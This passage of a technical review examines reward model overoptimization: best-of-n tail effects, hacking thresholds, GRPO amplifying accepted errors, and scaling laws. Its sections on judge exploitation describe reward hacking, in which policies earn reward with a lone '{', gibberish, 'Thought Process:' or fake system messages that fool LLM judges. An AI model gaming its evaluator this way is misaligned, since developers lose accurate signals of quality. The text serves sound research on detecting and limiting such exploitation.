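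It is unclear whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal. They infer that the errors are probably light-tailed too. However, a sample of that size provides little evidence about outputs rarer than one in 16,000. They also think the independence assumption is probably false in practice.

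Dropping that assumption can make things considerably worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of true value, but a tail whose length varies with that level. Pushing the measure up then drives the expected true value towards minus infinity. However, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, conclude that when both the true value and the error are light-tailed, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. This cannot be true of every form of dependence, because selection can fail even with normally distributed scores if the evaluator judges bad outputs less consistently than good ones.

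### When wrong answers receive more variable scores

An evaluator might well score bad outputs less consistently than good ones, since some mistakes are obvious and others convincing. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies this possibility for problems with checkable answers, treating best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one.

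Suppose that on some problem the scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of incorrect answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln n)

When n is small, the difference in means matters most. The second term grows with n, so the difference in spread eventually outweighs the difference in means. Combining the two differences gives four phases.

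| Scores of correct answers, compared with incorrect ones | Accuracy from n = 1 to n = 2 | Accuracy as n grows without limit | Typical curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, larger spread | rises | approaches 1 | steady improvement |
| Lower mean, larger spread | falls | approaches 1 | decline, then recovery |
| Higher mean, smaller spread | rises | approaches 0 | improvement, then decline |
| Lower mean, smaller spread | falls | approaches 0 | steady decline |

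Normally distributed scores therefore produce exploitation that turns into overoptimization when correct answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers' scores vary more (σ_w > σ_c). Even without heavy tails, best-of-n sampling almost always picks a wrong answer when n is large enough, and accuracy falls to zero. This is worse than the result of heavy-tailed independent errors, which return quality to the base policy's average.

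Setting the two expected maxima equal gives the approximate number of samples at which incorrect answers catch up:

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

This number is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. Suppose the means differ by 2 and σ_c is 1. If σ_w is 2, incorrect answers catch up at n of about 7. If σ_w is 1.5, they catch up at about 3,000, and if it is 1.25, at about 80 trillion. The last evaluator is safe in practice, although the theory puts all three in the same phase.

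Gui and colleagues reach a similar result for true values on a continuous scale. If the evaluator's error is normally distributed but has the most variance for the worst outputs, best-of-n eventually does worse than random selection. Even then, the evaluator's average preference and the n at which a problem would appear can both seem acceptable.

Yano and colleagues then tested six real reward models, of up to 8 billion parameters, on an existing dataset with 10,000 responses to each problem. The dataset covers 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model, with problems from school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. In 71 percent of cases, correct answers had the higher mean score and incorrect answers had the larger spread, which is the condition for exploitation. Correct answers had a lower mean and a larger spread in only 1.4 percent of cases.

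Results for one of the evaluators, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, show how little the overall figures reveal about the cases that go wrong:

| Accuracy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | n = 32 | n = 256 | n = 2,048 | n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 33.5% | 36.4% | 38.7% | 39.5% |
| Cases with exploitation | 15.7% | 16.2% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| All cases, with early stopping | 33.5% | 36.1% | 38.3% | 39.4% |
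| Cases with exploitation, with early stopping | 15.7% | 16.2% | 15.1% | 8.6% |

The fall in the second row is partly a selection effect, because Yano and colleagues grouped these cases for showing exploitation. The first row is therefore the better guide to the overall damage, and there accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192. That is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the 71 percent. Either the catch-up point usually lies beyond 8,192 samples, or the normal distribution describes the highest scores poorly. Some evidence supports the second explanation. For RAMO, another of the reward models, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for 47 percent of the sets of correct answers but only 4.7 percent of the sets of incorrect ones.

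The early stopping in the table is based on a test for oversampling that uses only the scores. As scores come in, the procedure fits a mixture of two normal distributions to them, treating the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers and the other as the scores of incorrect ones. If the distribution with the lower mean has the larger spread, the procedure estimates n* from the formula and stops once it has drawn more than n* samples, but never before 32. With the Skywork evaluator and a limit of 8,192 samples, this reduced the number of samples by 28 percent with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

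The test requires no answer key, so it is one of the few diagnostics that a developer could try on judgments about what people would approve of on reflection. But it assumes that the evaluator is right on average. In these experiments, correct answers had a higher mean score than incorrect ones in 89 percent of cases. If a judge systematically gave higher scores to wrong answers on moral questions, the test would identify those answers as correct. Such judgments also may not divide into two clusters, and Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work.

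### The hacking threshold

A developer who has some true labels can find the best n directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which the gold reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence continue to rise. For best-of-n, this threshold is the n at which the gold reward peaks.

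Their calculation uses the winner's rank u and its density nuⁿ⁻¹, as the derivation of the KL formula did. If Q(u) is the average gold reward of outputs at rank u, the expected gold reward of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) nuⁿ⁻¹ du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. At the threshold the derivative with respect to n is zero, which gives

∫ Q(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates Q from a sample of outputs with both a proxy and a gold score, solves this equation numerically, and rounds n to the nearest whole number.

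Khalaf and colleagues illustrate it with a gold reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. This reward rises with the evaluator's ranking until the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. Solving the integral shows that the expected gold reward peaks at n = √(12 × 13), or about 12.5. It is 0.19 for a single sample, 0.68 for 12 or 13 samples, 0.27 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. Beyond 156 samples, best-of-n does worse than picking an output at random.

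The formula for V(n) shows that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so compressing them into a range from 0 to 1 does not change which output wins unless it creates ties. The formula also shows how quickly selection concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as n grows. At n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1 percent of the base policy's outputs almost half the time. A flaw confined to that 1 percent can therefore determine the results of best-of-64.

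Gui and colleagues proved that V(n) can decline only if Q declines somewhere, and that V(n) never has more peaks and troughs than Q. They also showed that a flaw in the top fraction δ of outputs has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, so an evaluator that works well in best-of-100 may still fail in best-of-10,000. Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger result, that the gold reward has at most one turning point as n grows, but this is safe to assume only if Q also has at most one turning point.

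When a large n does harm, they recommend hedging, which means relying less on the highest score. One of their methods, soft best-of-n, draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If λ is zero, the evaluator's scores have no effect, while a very large λ reproduces ordinary best-of-n. HedgeTune can tune λ as well as n.

They tested this on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, written by a model with about a billion parameters. They corrupted the evaluator so that within its top scores, better summaries ranked lower. Even when the corruption affected only the top 5 percent of scores, soft best-of-n with the optimal λ achieved about 10 percent higher expected gold reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at n of about 50.

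A more natural test used an artificial gold reward, proxies with 44 million parameters, and a dataset of 12,600 responses per prompt. The gold reward often rose and then fell as n increased, especially when the proxy had less training data or when a quarter of its training labels were wrong. Hedging recovered the peak value and largely avoided the decline. In some runs the proxy was misleading from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all. In others the gold reward stayed flat or fell at moderate n and rose again later, so anyone who stopped when it first stalled or fell would have missed the later rise.

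HedgeTune, however, needs gold scores for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest obtaining them from a language model judge or from a reward model too expensive for routine use. The chosen n then protects only against errors that the second evaluator does not share. Calibrating a forecast of people's considered approval in this way would require first trusting some other forecast of it.

### How often more samples do harm

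The rise and fall also appears when an evaluator has learned directly from correct answers. In an informal experiment, Zephyr 1.6B, a model weak at mathematics, generated many solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. A classifier trained on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions then scored the solutions to problems it had not seen, and the highest-scoring solution to each was selected. As the number of candidates increased, the accuracy of the selected solutions often rose and then fell. This happened even though the solutions were not written to fool the classifier and the problems were of the same kind as those in its training data.

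However, this decline does not always occur. Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics datasets and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both question and answer, no accuracy curve showed a statistically supported decline up to n = 256. The clearest decline occurred when the reward models saw only the answer. With one of them, accuracy on MATH peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256.

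They also analysed 65 combinations of a task and a reward model on public data and found few failures in the top scores, all of them in code generation. That dataset has only 32 responses per prompt, so it cannot show what happens at larger n.

Results outside language are similarly mixed. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested best-of-n on robot-control models, using evaluators with deliberate errors. Across all 60 cases, going from 1 sample to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. A perfect evaluator would have raised it to 49.8 percent. But in one group of tasks involving human safety, safe completion fell from 82 percent at n = 30 to 70 percent at n = 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. This group was chosen because it showed the effect strongly, so it provides little evidence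 of how common such declines are.

These averages are encouraging for a developer who wants better outputs overall, but they don't show which prompts are getting worse. A modest average gain can coexist with a steep decline on some prompts.

### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

None of the three senses of equal capability set out earlier (size, solving and judging) specifies how the evaluator's errors are distributed. Judging accuracy is the most relevant of the three, but it bears directly only on the first step of selection, from one sample to two. In the analysis by Yano and colleagues, a judge's AUC on a problem determines whether two samples are better than one. On a problem that the policy gets right 60 percent of the time, a judge with an AUC of 0.68 raises accuracy to about 69 percent at n = 2. The same AUC is compatible with accuracy close to 100 percent or close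 to zero at n = 1,000.

For example, suppose two judges have normally distributed scores and an AUC of 0.90 on some problem, and both score correct answers 1.81 points higher on average than incorrect ones. The first has a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of answer, so more samples always help. The second has a standard deviation of 0.6 for correct answers and 1.28 for incorrect ones. By the formula for n*, the incorrect answers catch up at about 35 samples, and after that the second judge gets steadily worse. Gui and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation where best-of-n failed even though the evaluator's rank accuracy was 0.828.

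In their tests on real reward models, however, where they could check against true answers, rank accuracy predicted which combinations of task and reward model would benefit from a cap on n about as well as their own measure of the top scores did. This suggests that evaluators with good average accuracy also tend to have fewer bad outputs among those they score highest, though the mathematics doesn't require it. A more accurate judge is therefore a reasonable choice at moderate n, but this evidence comes from small pools and from tasks with answer keys.

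To show that best-of-1,000 is safe with a particular judge, a developer would need to know the quality of the outputs that the judge scores in roughly the top 0.1 percent. The developer cannot measure this directly without an answer key. A judge as capable as the policy could have either of the two error patterns in the example, and its AUC would be 0.90 in both cases.

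## How reinforcement learning amplifies an accepted error

Each reinforcement learning update starts from the policy the previous one produced, so an error the evaluator accepts can become more common with every update. How fast it spreads depends on how the training algorithm turns scores into updates.

### One step of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, as a cheaper form of an older method that trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt. One step works as follows:

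1. The current policy writes a group of responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The evaluator scores every response.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage.
4. An update raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for responses with a negative one. A clipping rule discourages large changes in a single update, and developers can add a KL penalty.

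The next step samples from the updated policy.

If the evaluator can only accept or reject responses, a response's advantage depends on how many responses in its group the evaluator accepts. If it accepts a share q of a group of 8, each accepted response has an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

| Responses accepted, out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted response | Advantage of each rejected response |
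|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a policy answers a hard problem eight times. The judge correctly rejects the first seven answers but accepts the eighth, which is nonsense. The eighth answer gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a correct answer would have received in its place, and the update reinforces every token in it.

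### How reinforced errors compound

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe GRPO with an equation from evolutionary biology. They sort responses into recurring kinds and treat the average advantage of each kind as its fitness. Kinds with above-average fitness spread and the others decline. In the simplest case there are only good and bad responses, and the share p of bad ones changes at the rate

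dp/dt = η p²(1 − p)² (A_bad − A_good)

where η is the learning rate and A is the average advantage of each kind.

When bad responses are rare but have the higher advantage, their probability p grows at a rate roughly proportional to p². One factor of p arises because training can only reinforce an error when the policy samples it, and the other because a given update changes a small probability by only a small amount. As long as the advantages stay about the same, each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. An error that takes 40 steps to go from 1 to 2 percent of responses takes 20 more to reach 4 percent and another 10 to reach 8 percent. An error that starts out half as common takes about twice as long to become common. These figures are only a rough guide to real training, because a language model uses the same weights for every kind of response, so an update to one kind also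 affects others.

Rad and colleagues' main result is that reinforcement learning can work with an imperfect judge. They assume that the judge accepts all wrong answers with the same probability. The outcome then depends only on the share of right answers it accepts minus its false-positive rate. If the difference is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, and the judge's errors only slow this down. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, explains that subtracting the group's average reward cancels a uniform false-positive rate and leaves a weaker signal that still points in the right direction. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy to write Python code with artificially corrupted rewards, accuracy on new problems rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

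In the running example, the judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones. The difference is 30 points, so by this theory training should succeed. Wrong answers have a negative advantage on average because their 50 percent acceptance rate is below the overall rate of 68 percent.

Real judges, however, tend to find some wrong answers more convincing than others. Suppose that 3 percent of the policy's responses are wrong in a particularly persuasive way and that the judge accepts 90 percent of these. Its overall false-positive rate can still be 50 percent. In a large group where the judge accepts a share q of responses, a kind of response that it accepts with probability a has an average advantage of

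(a − q)/√(q(1 − q))

With q at 0.68, this is 0.47 for the persuasive errors and 0.26 for right answers, so both become more common at the expense of the other wrong answers. Once most responses are right answers, q approaches 0.80 and the share of right answers stops growing. The share of persuasive errors keeps growing because the judge still accepts them more often than average. Given enough training, the kind of response that the judge accepts most often should become the most common, so right answers should replace the persuasive errors only if the judge accepts some kind of right answer even more often.

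*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring false positives in programming, where a set of tests passes some incorrect programs. The harm on tasks outside training stayed within a margin the researchers had set in advance. But in the same run, close to half of the reward given by mistake went to real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could have identified beforehand. Three unrelated base models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs before training, so the faulty tests were selecting errors that the models could already make.

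### Which errors a policy exploits first

Even with a list of outputs that fool a judge, we can't tell which of them a policy will learn to use. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with GRPO. A program compared each answer with a reference answer, and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge rechecked the answers the program rejected. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply, but a check by GPT-4o showed no such improvement. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or with long stretches of gibberish.

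Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned this judge to verify answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed test set. The original model also accepted many nonsense answers in tests, but the policy did not exploit it during training.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this difference with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

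A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewards it earns per step at the start of training. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2 percent of the policy's responses and is accepted by the judge 61 percent of the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1. A pattern that the judge accepts 90 percent of the time but that appears in only 0.6 percent of responses has an exposure of about 1.4. Ranking the two by the judge's false-positive rate alone would make the rarer pattern look more dangerous.

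To test the idea, the researchers used 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues. Examples are a lone "{", random characters, "Final Decision: Yes" repeated five times, and a claim that "advanced algorithms" have found the answer correct. None contains mathematics. The seven judges ranged from 0.5 billion to 35 billion parameters, and all could compare the policy's answer with a reference. Before training, the researchers showed each judge all 14 patterns as answers to 471 problems and recorded how often it accepted them.

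The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never produced these patterns by itself, so the researchers trained it to do so. They fine-tuned three versions of the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 percent of the training examples, with a different percentage in each version. This let the researchers vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

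Of the 36 main runs, 33 had planted patterns and 3 were controls. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 8 responses sampled for each of 32 prompts per step. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that showed it and passed the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

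The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. In 5 of them, that pattern was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy produced most often.

The researchers also recorded predictions for ten more runs before training. Four of these repeated a main run with a rule that rejected one of the patterns. The other six had only two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. The researchers chose these patterns so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions.

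| Predictor | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Runs with one pattern blocked (4) | Runs with two planted patterns (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The table shows the number of runs in which each predictor correctly identified the first pattern exploited. Exposure has a smaller advantage over false-positive rates in predicting whether the policy exploits a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97 percent of the time, and a higher false-positive rate 94 percent of the time. Testing the judge alone is therefore quite informative, especially when the test finds almost nothing to exploit. One 0.5-billion-parameter judge, trained to give only a verdict,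 accepted no pattern on more than 0.4 percent of problems, and the policy never exploited it.

Exposure also explains the difference between the two judges in Huang and colleagues' experiment. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems, and the original judge accepted it on 13 percent. On hard prompts, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original judge in one.

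### Several hundred rewards before exploitation

In the main runs, a pattern was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before the policy counted as exploiting it. The time this took was close to inversely proportional to exposure, as the p² growth in the simple model would suggest. In these runs, the policy never reached that point for a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

Lyu and colleagues fitted a line relating the logarithm of exposure to the logarithm of the step at which exploitation began. The line predicts exploitation at about step 87 for an exposure of 3.1. They later planted two patterns, with leading exposures of 3.3 and 3.4, in two separate runs. Exploitation began sooner, at steps 60 and 50, but still within the range they had predicted.

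Without compounding, a pattern would earn rewards at a constant rate equal to its exposure. In the main runs, the patterns that the policy exploited first earned rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times that rate, averaged over the period before exploitation. In the six runs with two planted patterns, the rate was 2.1 to 3.4 times the initial exposure.

Exposure predicts only which pattern the policy exploits first, because the group average changes as that pattern spreads. In one run, the judge accepted "{" 69 percent of the time and "Thought process:" 86 percent of the time, but the policy initially produced "{" nearly four times as often. The policy began to exploit "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" at step 50, and by step 300 "Thought process:" had replaced "{". Once "{" filled most groups, the average acceptance rate was close to 69 percent, and only a pattern that the judge accepted more often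 could gain on it. A pattern with a higher acceptance rate also replaced the first one in two of the other three runs of this design. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped producing the pattern that the judge accepted more often, so the first pattern remained. Longer training can therefore move a policy from an error it makes often to one that the judge accepts more reliably, as long as the policy still produces both.

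Blocking a pattern gave little protection. When the researchers added a rule against the pattern that had won a main run, the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than before. In one of these runs, exposure wrongly predicted that the replacement would be a fake system message. The judge accepted this message 30 percent of the time, but it also accepted 26 percent of the starting policy's responses, so the message had almost no advantage.

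### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues ran the four main judges on two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Before training, the policy succeeded in about 17 percent of its attempts at the hard problems and 76 percent of its attempts at the easy ones. The policy exploited a pattern in 7 of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the matching 12 on easy problems. Some patterns in the easy runs did not spread despite exposures as high as 9.4.

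In the first 10 steps, the judges accepted 14.7 percent of the responses that showed one of the patterns, on both hard and easy problems. The three vulnerable judges accepted other responses less often on hard problems, so their overall acceptance rates were 19 to 23 percent on hard problems and 61 to 67 percent on easy ones. The formula for groups of 8 therefore gives an accepted response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one.

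Responses that show a pattern also have a negative advantage when the judge rejects them, so the average over both cases matters more. For the earlier pattern, which the judge accepts 61 percent of the time, the average advantage is (0.61 − 0.21)/0.41, or about 1.0, if the judge accepts 21 percent of all responses. If it accepts 64 percent, the average advantage is slightly negative, at −0.06. The judge accepts the pattern equally often in both cases, but it accepts ordinary responses more often on easy problems. A score that multiplies this average advantage by how often the policy produces the pattern predicted exploitation slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it was correctly low for high-exposure patterns on easy problems.

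The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. If difficulty does explain most of the gap, exploitation is most likely on the tasks where a developer most needs a judge's help. The formula also implies that a stricter judge gives a larger advantage to any error it still accepts, because rejecting more ordinary wrong answers lowers the average acceptance rate.

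### How rarely some policies produce these errors

Without the seeding, selection pressure was weak. Lyu and colleagues checked 174,760 responses from the policy before seeding, and only 19 showed any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the patterns' combined exposure would be below 0.03. At that rate, earning 500 rewards would take about 18,000 steps, or 60 times the length of these runs. This calculation assumes a constant rate, but reinforcement could raise it and other changes during training could lower it. The three control runs, on hard problems against the most vulnerable judge, showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

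This strongly supports the view that limited training often keeps exploitation small. The judge in the control runs had serious flaws and nothing penalized departure from the base policy, yet the policy did not learn to exploit the judge. For this policy and these patterns, the rarity of the errors was enough to prevent exploitation. The results at the planted doses also support this view. With the four main judges, the policy exploited the pattern in none of the 112 combinations of run and pattern at the lowest dose, 2 of 112 at the middle dose and 7 of 112 at the highest. With so few cases, however, the test for an effect of dose narrowly missed statistical significance.

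Other policies have found similar errors that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues' policy did so after about 3.7 million responses, nearly 50 times the 76,800 in each of Lyu and colleagues' runs. But a policy does not always need that many. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy in a run with about 120,000 responses, using REINFORCE (a simpler method than GRPO) and a small KL penalty. By the end, 94 percent of the policy's answers consisted only of "Thought Process:". The judge had 72 billion parameters and access to reference answers, and it accepted about 90 percent of the policy's empty answers.

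Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues started from pretrained models, while Lyu and colleagues used a model already trained to follow instructions. Pretrained models may produce fragments such as "Thought Process:" more often, but neither of the first two papers reports how common these were at the start, so their exposure cannot be calculated.

It is also unclear whether exposure has the same effect in larger batches. Lyu and colleagues always used 256 responses per step, so their results don't show whether a pattern's influence depends on the number of rewards it receives or on their share of the batch. Huang and colleagues used 8,192 responses per step, which would multiply any pattern's exposure by 32 but leave its share of the batch unchanged. Because GRPO averages its update over the batch, the pattern may have no more influence on each step.

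### Errors that no detector looks for

The evidence for exposure comes from one small policy, 300 steps of training and mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not fully independent. Larger policies may find errors outside the 14 patterns, and planting a pattern does not reproduce how a policy would develop it naturally.

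A more serious limitation is that all 14 patterns are crude. The detectors assign a response to a pattern only if the pattern dominates it. Any response with a final answer in the required format or real mathematical work counts as an ordinary attempt. These experiments therefore could not have detected exploitation through plausible but wrong solutions, such as the faulty addition described earlier. A judge with a reference answer would probably have rejected that solution.

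Policies make plausible mistakes far more often than they answer with a lone "{", so the reassuring figure of 19 in 174,760 does not apply to such mistakes. In the running example, persuasive errors made up 3 percent of responses and the judge accepted 90 percent of them. With 256 responses per step, their exposure would be about 6.9 even if none were planted. Rarity would therefore not stop them from taking over, but they still might not, because right answers would compete with them and patterns with higher exposures failed to spread on easy problems.

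Measuring exposure also requires knowing which outputs are errors. A developer can easily test whether a judge accepts a lone "{", but can't run the same test for persuasive mistakes about what people would approve of on reflection, because there is no answer key.

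## Scaling laws for evaluator size, policy size and optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured exploitation with an artificial gold reward. The claim that overoptimization grows predictably with selection pressure comes from the equations they fitted. They also varied evaluator size and policy size separately, so their results bear on the dispute about equal capability.

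### A reward model as the truth

The experiment copied the setup of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which the researchers first fine-tuned on human demonstrations. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. In each pair of responses to the same prompt, the preferred response was always the one with the higher gold reward. The researchers collected 100,000 such comparisons, kept 10 percent for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

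They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and PPO, the older reinforcement learning method that GRPO simplifies. The gold model scored the results but did not influence the optimization. They scaled the gold reward so that zero is the initial policy's average score and one unit is one standard deviation.

One of their examples uses a 12-million-parameter proxy to select answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer selected from 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The answer selected from 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, the selected answer was a remark about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Scores on single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many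 questions.

### The two laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward R follows

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β take different values for each method and each evaluator. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of a KL penalty, for which researchers use the same letter.)

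Multiplied out, the best-of-n law is α√KL − β × KL, where the first term is a gain and the second is a loss. The coefficient α is the initial rate at which gold reward rises with d = √KL, and β determines how quickly that rate declines. Normally distributed scores would produce the square root, since the highest of n scores grows with √(ln n) and the KL divergence of best-of-n is roughly ln n. In the reinforcement learning law, ln d replaces one factor of d in the loss term, so the decline is more gradual.

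The gold reward peaks where the derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n this is α − 2βd = 0, which gives

- a peak at d = α/(2β), or a KL divergence of α²/(4β²)
- a gold reward of α²/(4β) at the peak

For reinforcement learning the condition is α − β − β ln d = 0, which gives

- a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1)
- a gold reward of βe^(α/β − 1) at the peak

Best-of-n loses everything it gained once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the factor is e², or about 7.4.

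Consider a hypothetical evaluator with α = 1 and β = 0.25 under best-of-n. The gold reward rises steeply to 0.90 at 16 samples and peaks at 1.0 at 148. It stays nearly flat up to 1,000 samples, then falls to 0.66 at 60,000. A second evaluator has the same α but half the β.

| n | KL divergence in nats | Gold reward, β = 0.25 | Gold reward, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
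| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 | 2.00 |

Halving β doubles the peak reward and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs, which moves the peak from 148 samples to 24 million. A developer who tested the evaluator with the smaller β on up to 60,000 samples would see only improvement, even though the law predicts an eventual decline for any positive β. The peak is even more sensitive to β in reinforcement learning. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the peak reward from 1.36 to 1.79.

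The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the law predicted the new results well. The reinforcement learning law is less well supported near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The researchers chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well. They found no satisfactory equation for the proxy reward.

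They also suggested that independent, normally distributed errors, which slow the rise in gold reward without reversing it, would lower α. They attributed most of β to optimized outputs leaving the range of the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The experiment did not isolate this cause. Heavy-tailed errors, or errors that vary more for bad outputs, could also make the gold reward fall without any change in the kind of output.

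### Larger evaluators and more data

For both methods, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count, so going from 3 million to 30 million parameters lowered β about as much as going from 300 million to 3 billion. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, so the whole benefit of a larger proxy appeared as a lower β. If the logarithmic trend continued, β would reach zero at some finite size and overoptimization would disappear, but no experiment has tested this.

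The largest proxy, with 3 billion parameters, was 2.5 times the size of the 1.2-billion-parameter policy. Gao and colleagues report that gold reward rose and then fell across the whole size comparison, and they mention no exception for proxies larger than the policy. In a separate reinforcement learning comparison, they report that the 3-billion-parameter proxy gave results similar to those of a 12-million-parameter proxy, with which gold reward peaked during training. So an evaluator larger than the policy did not prevent overoptimization, though the paper gives no figures for when the decline began or how large it was at that size.

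More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, although the coefficients followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training once on 8,000 different comparisons did.

The researchers suspected that two reward models with the same average error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much training data they had. They found weak evidence for this. If the hypothesis holds generally, a developer could estimate robustness from an ordinary accuracy test.

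Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found evidence against such a general rule in creative writing. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter language model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It labelled data for judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These judges trained policies through online direct preference optimization (online DPO), in which the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes the chosen story more probable relative to the other.

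At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold evaluator. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment does not show that reasoning itself caused the lower peak ratings. Raychev and colleagues also compared training checkpoints of one 4-billion-parameter judge. A checkpoint with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3 percent.

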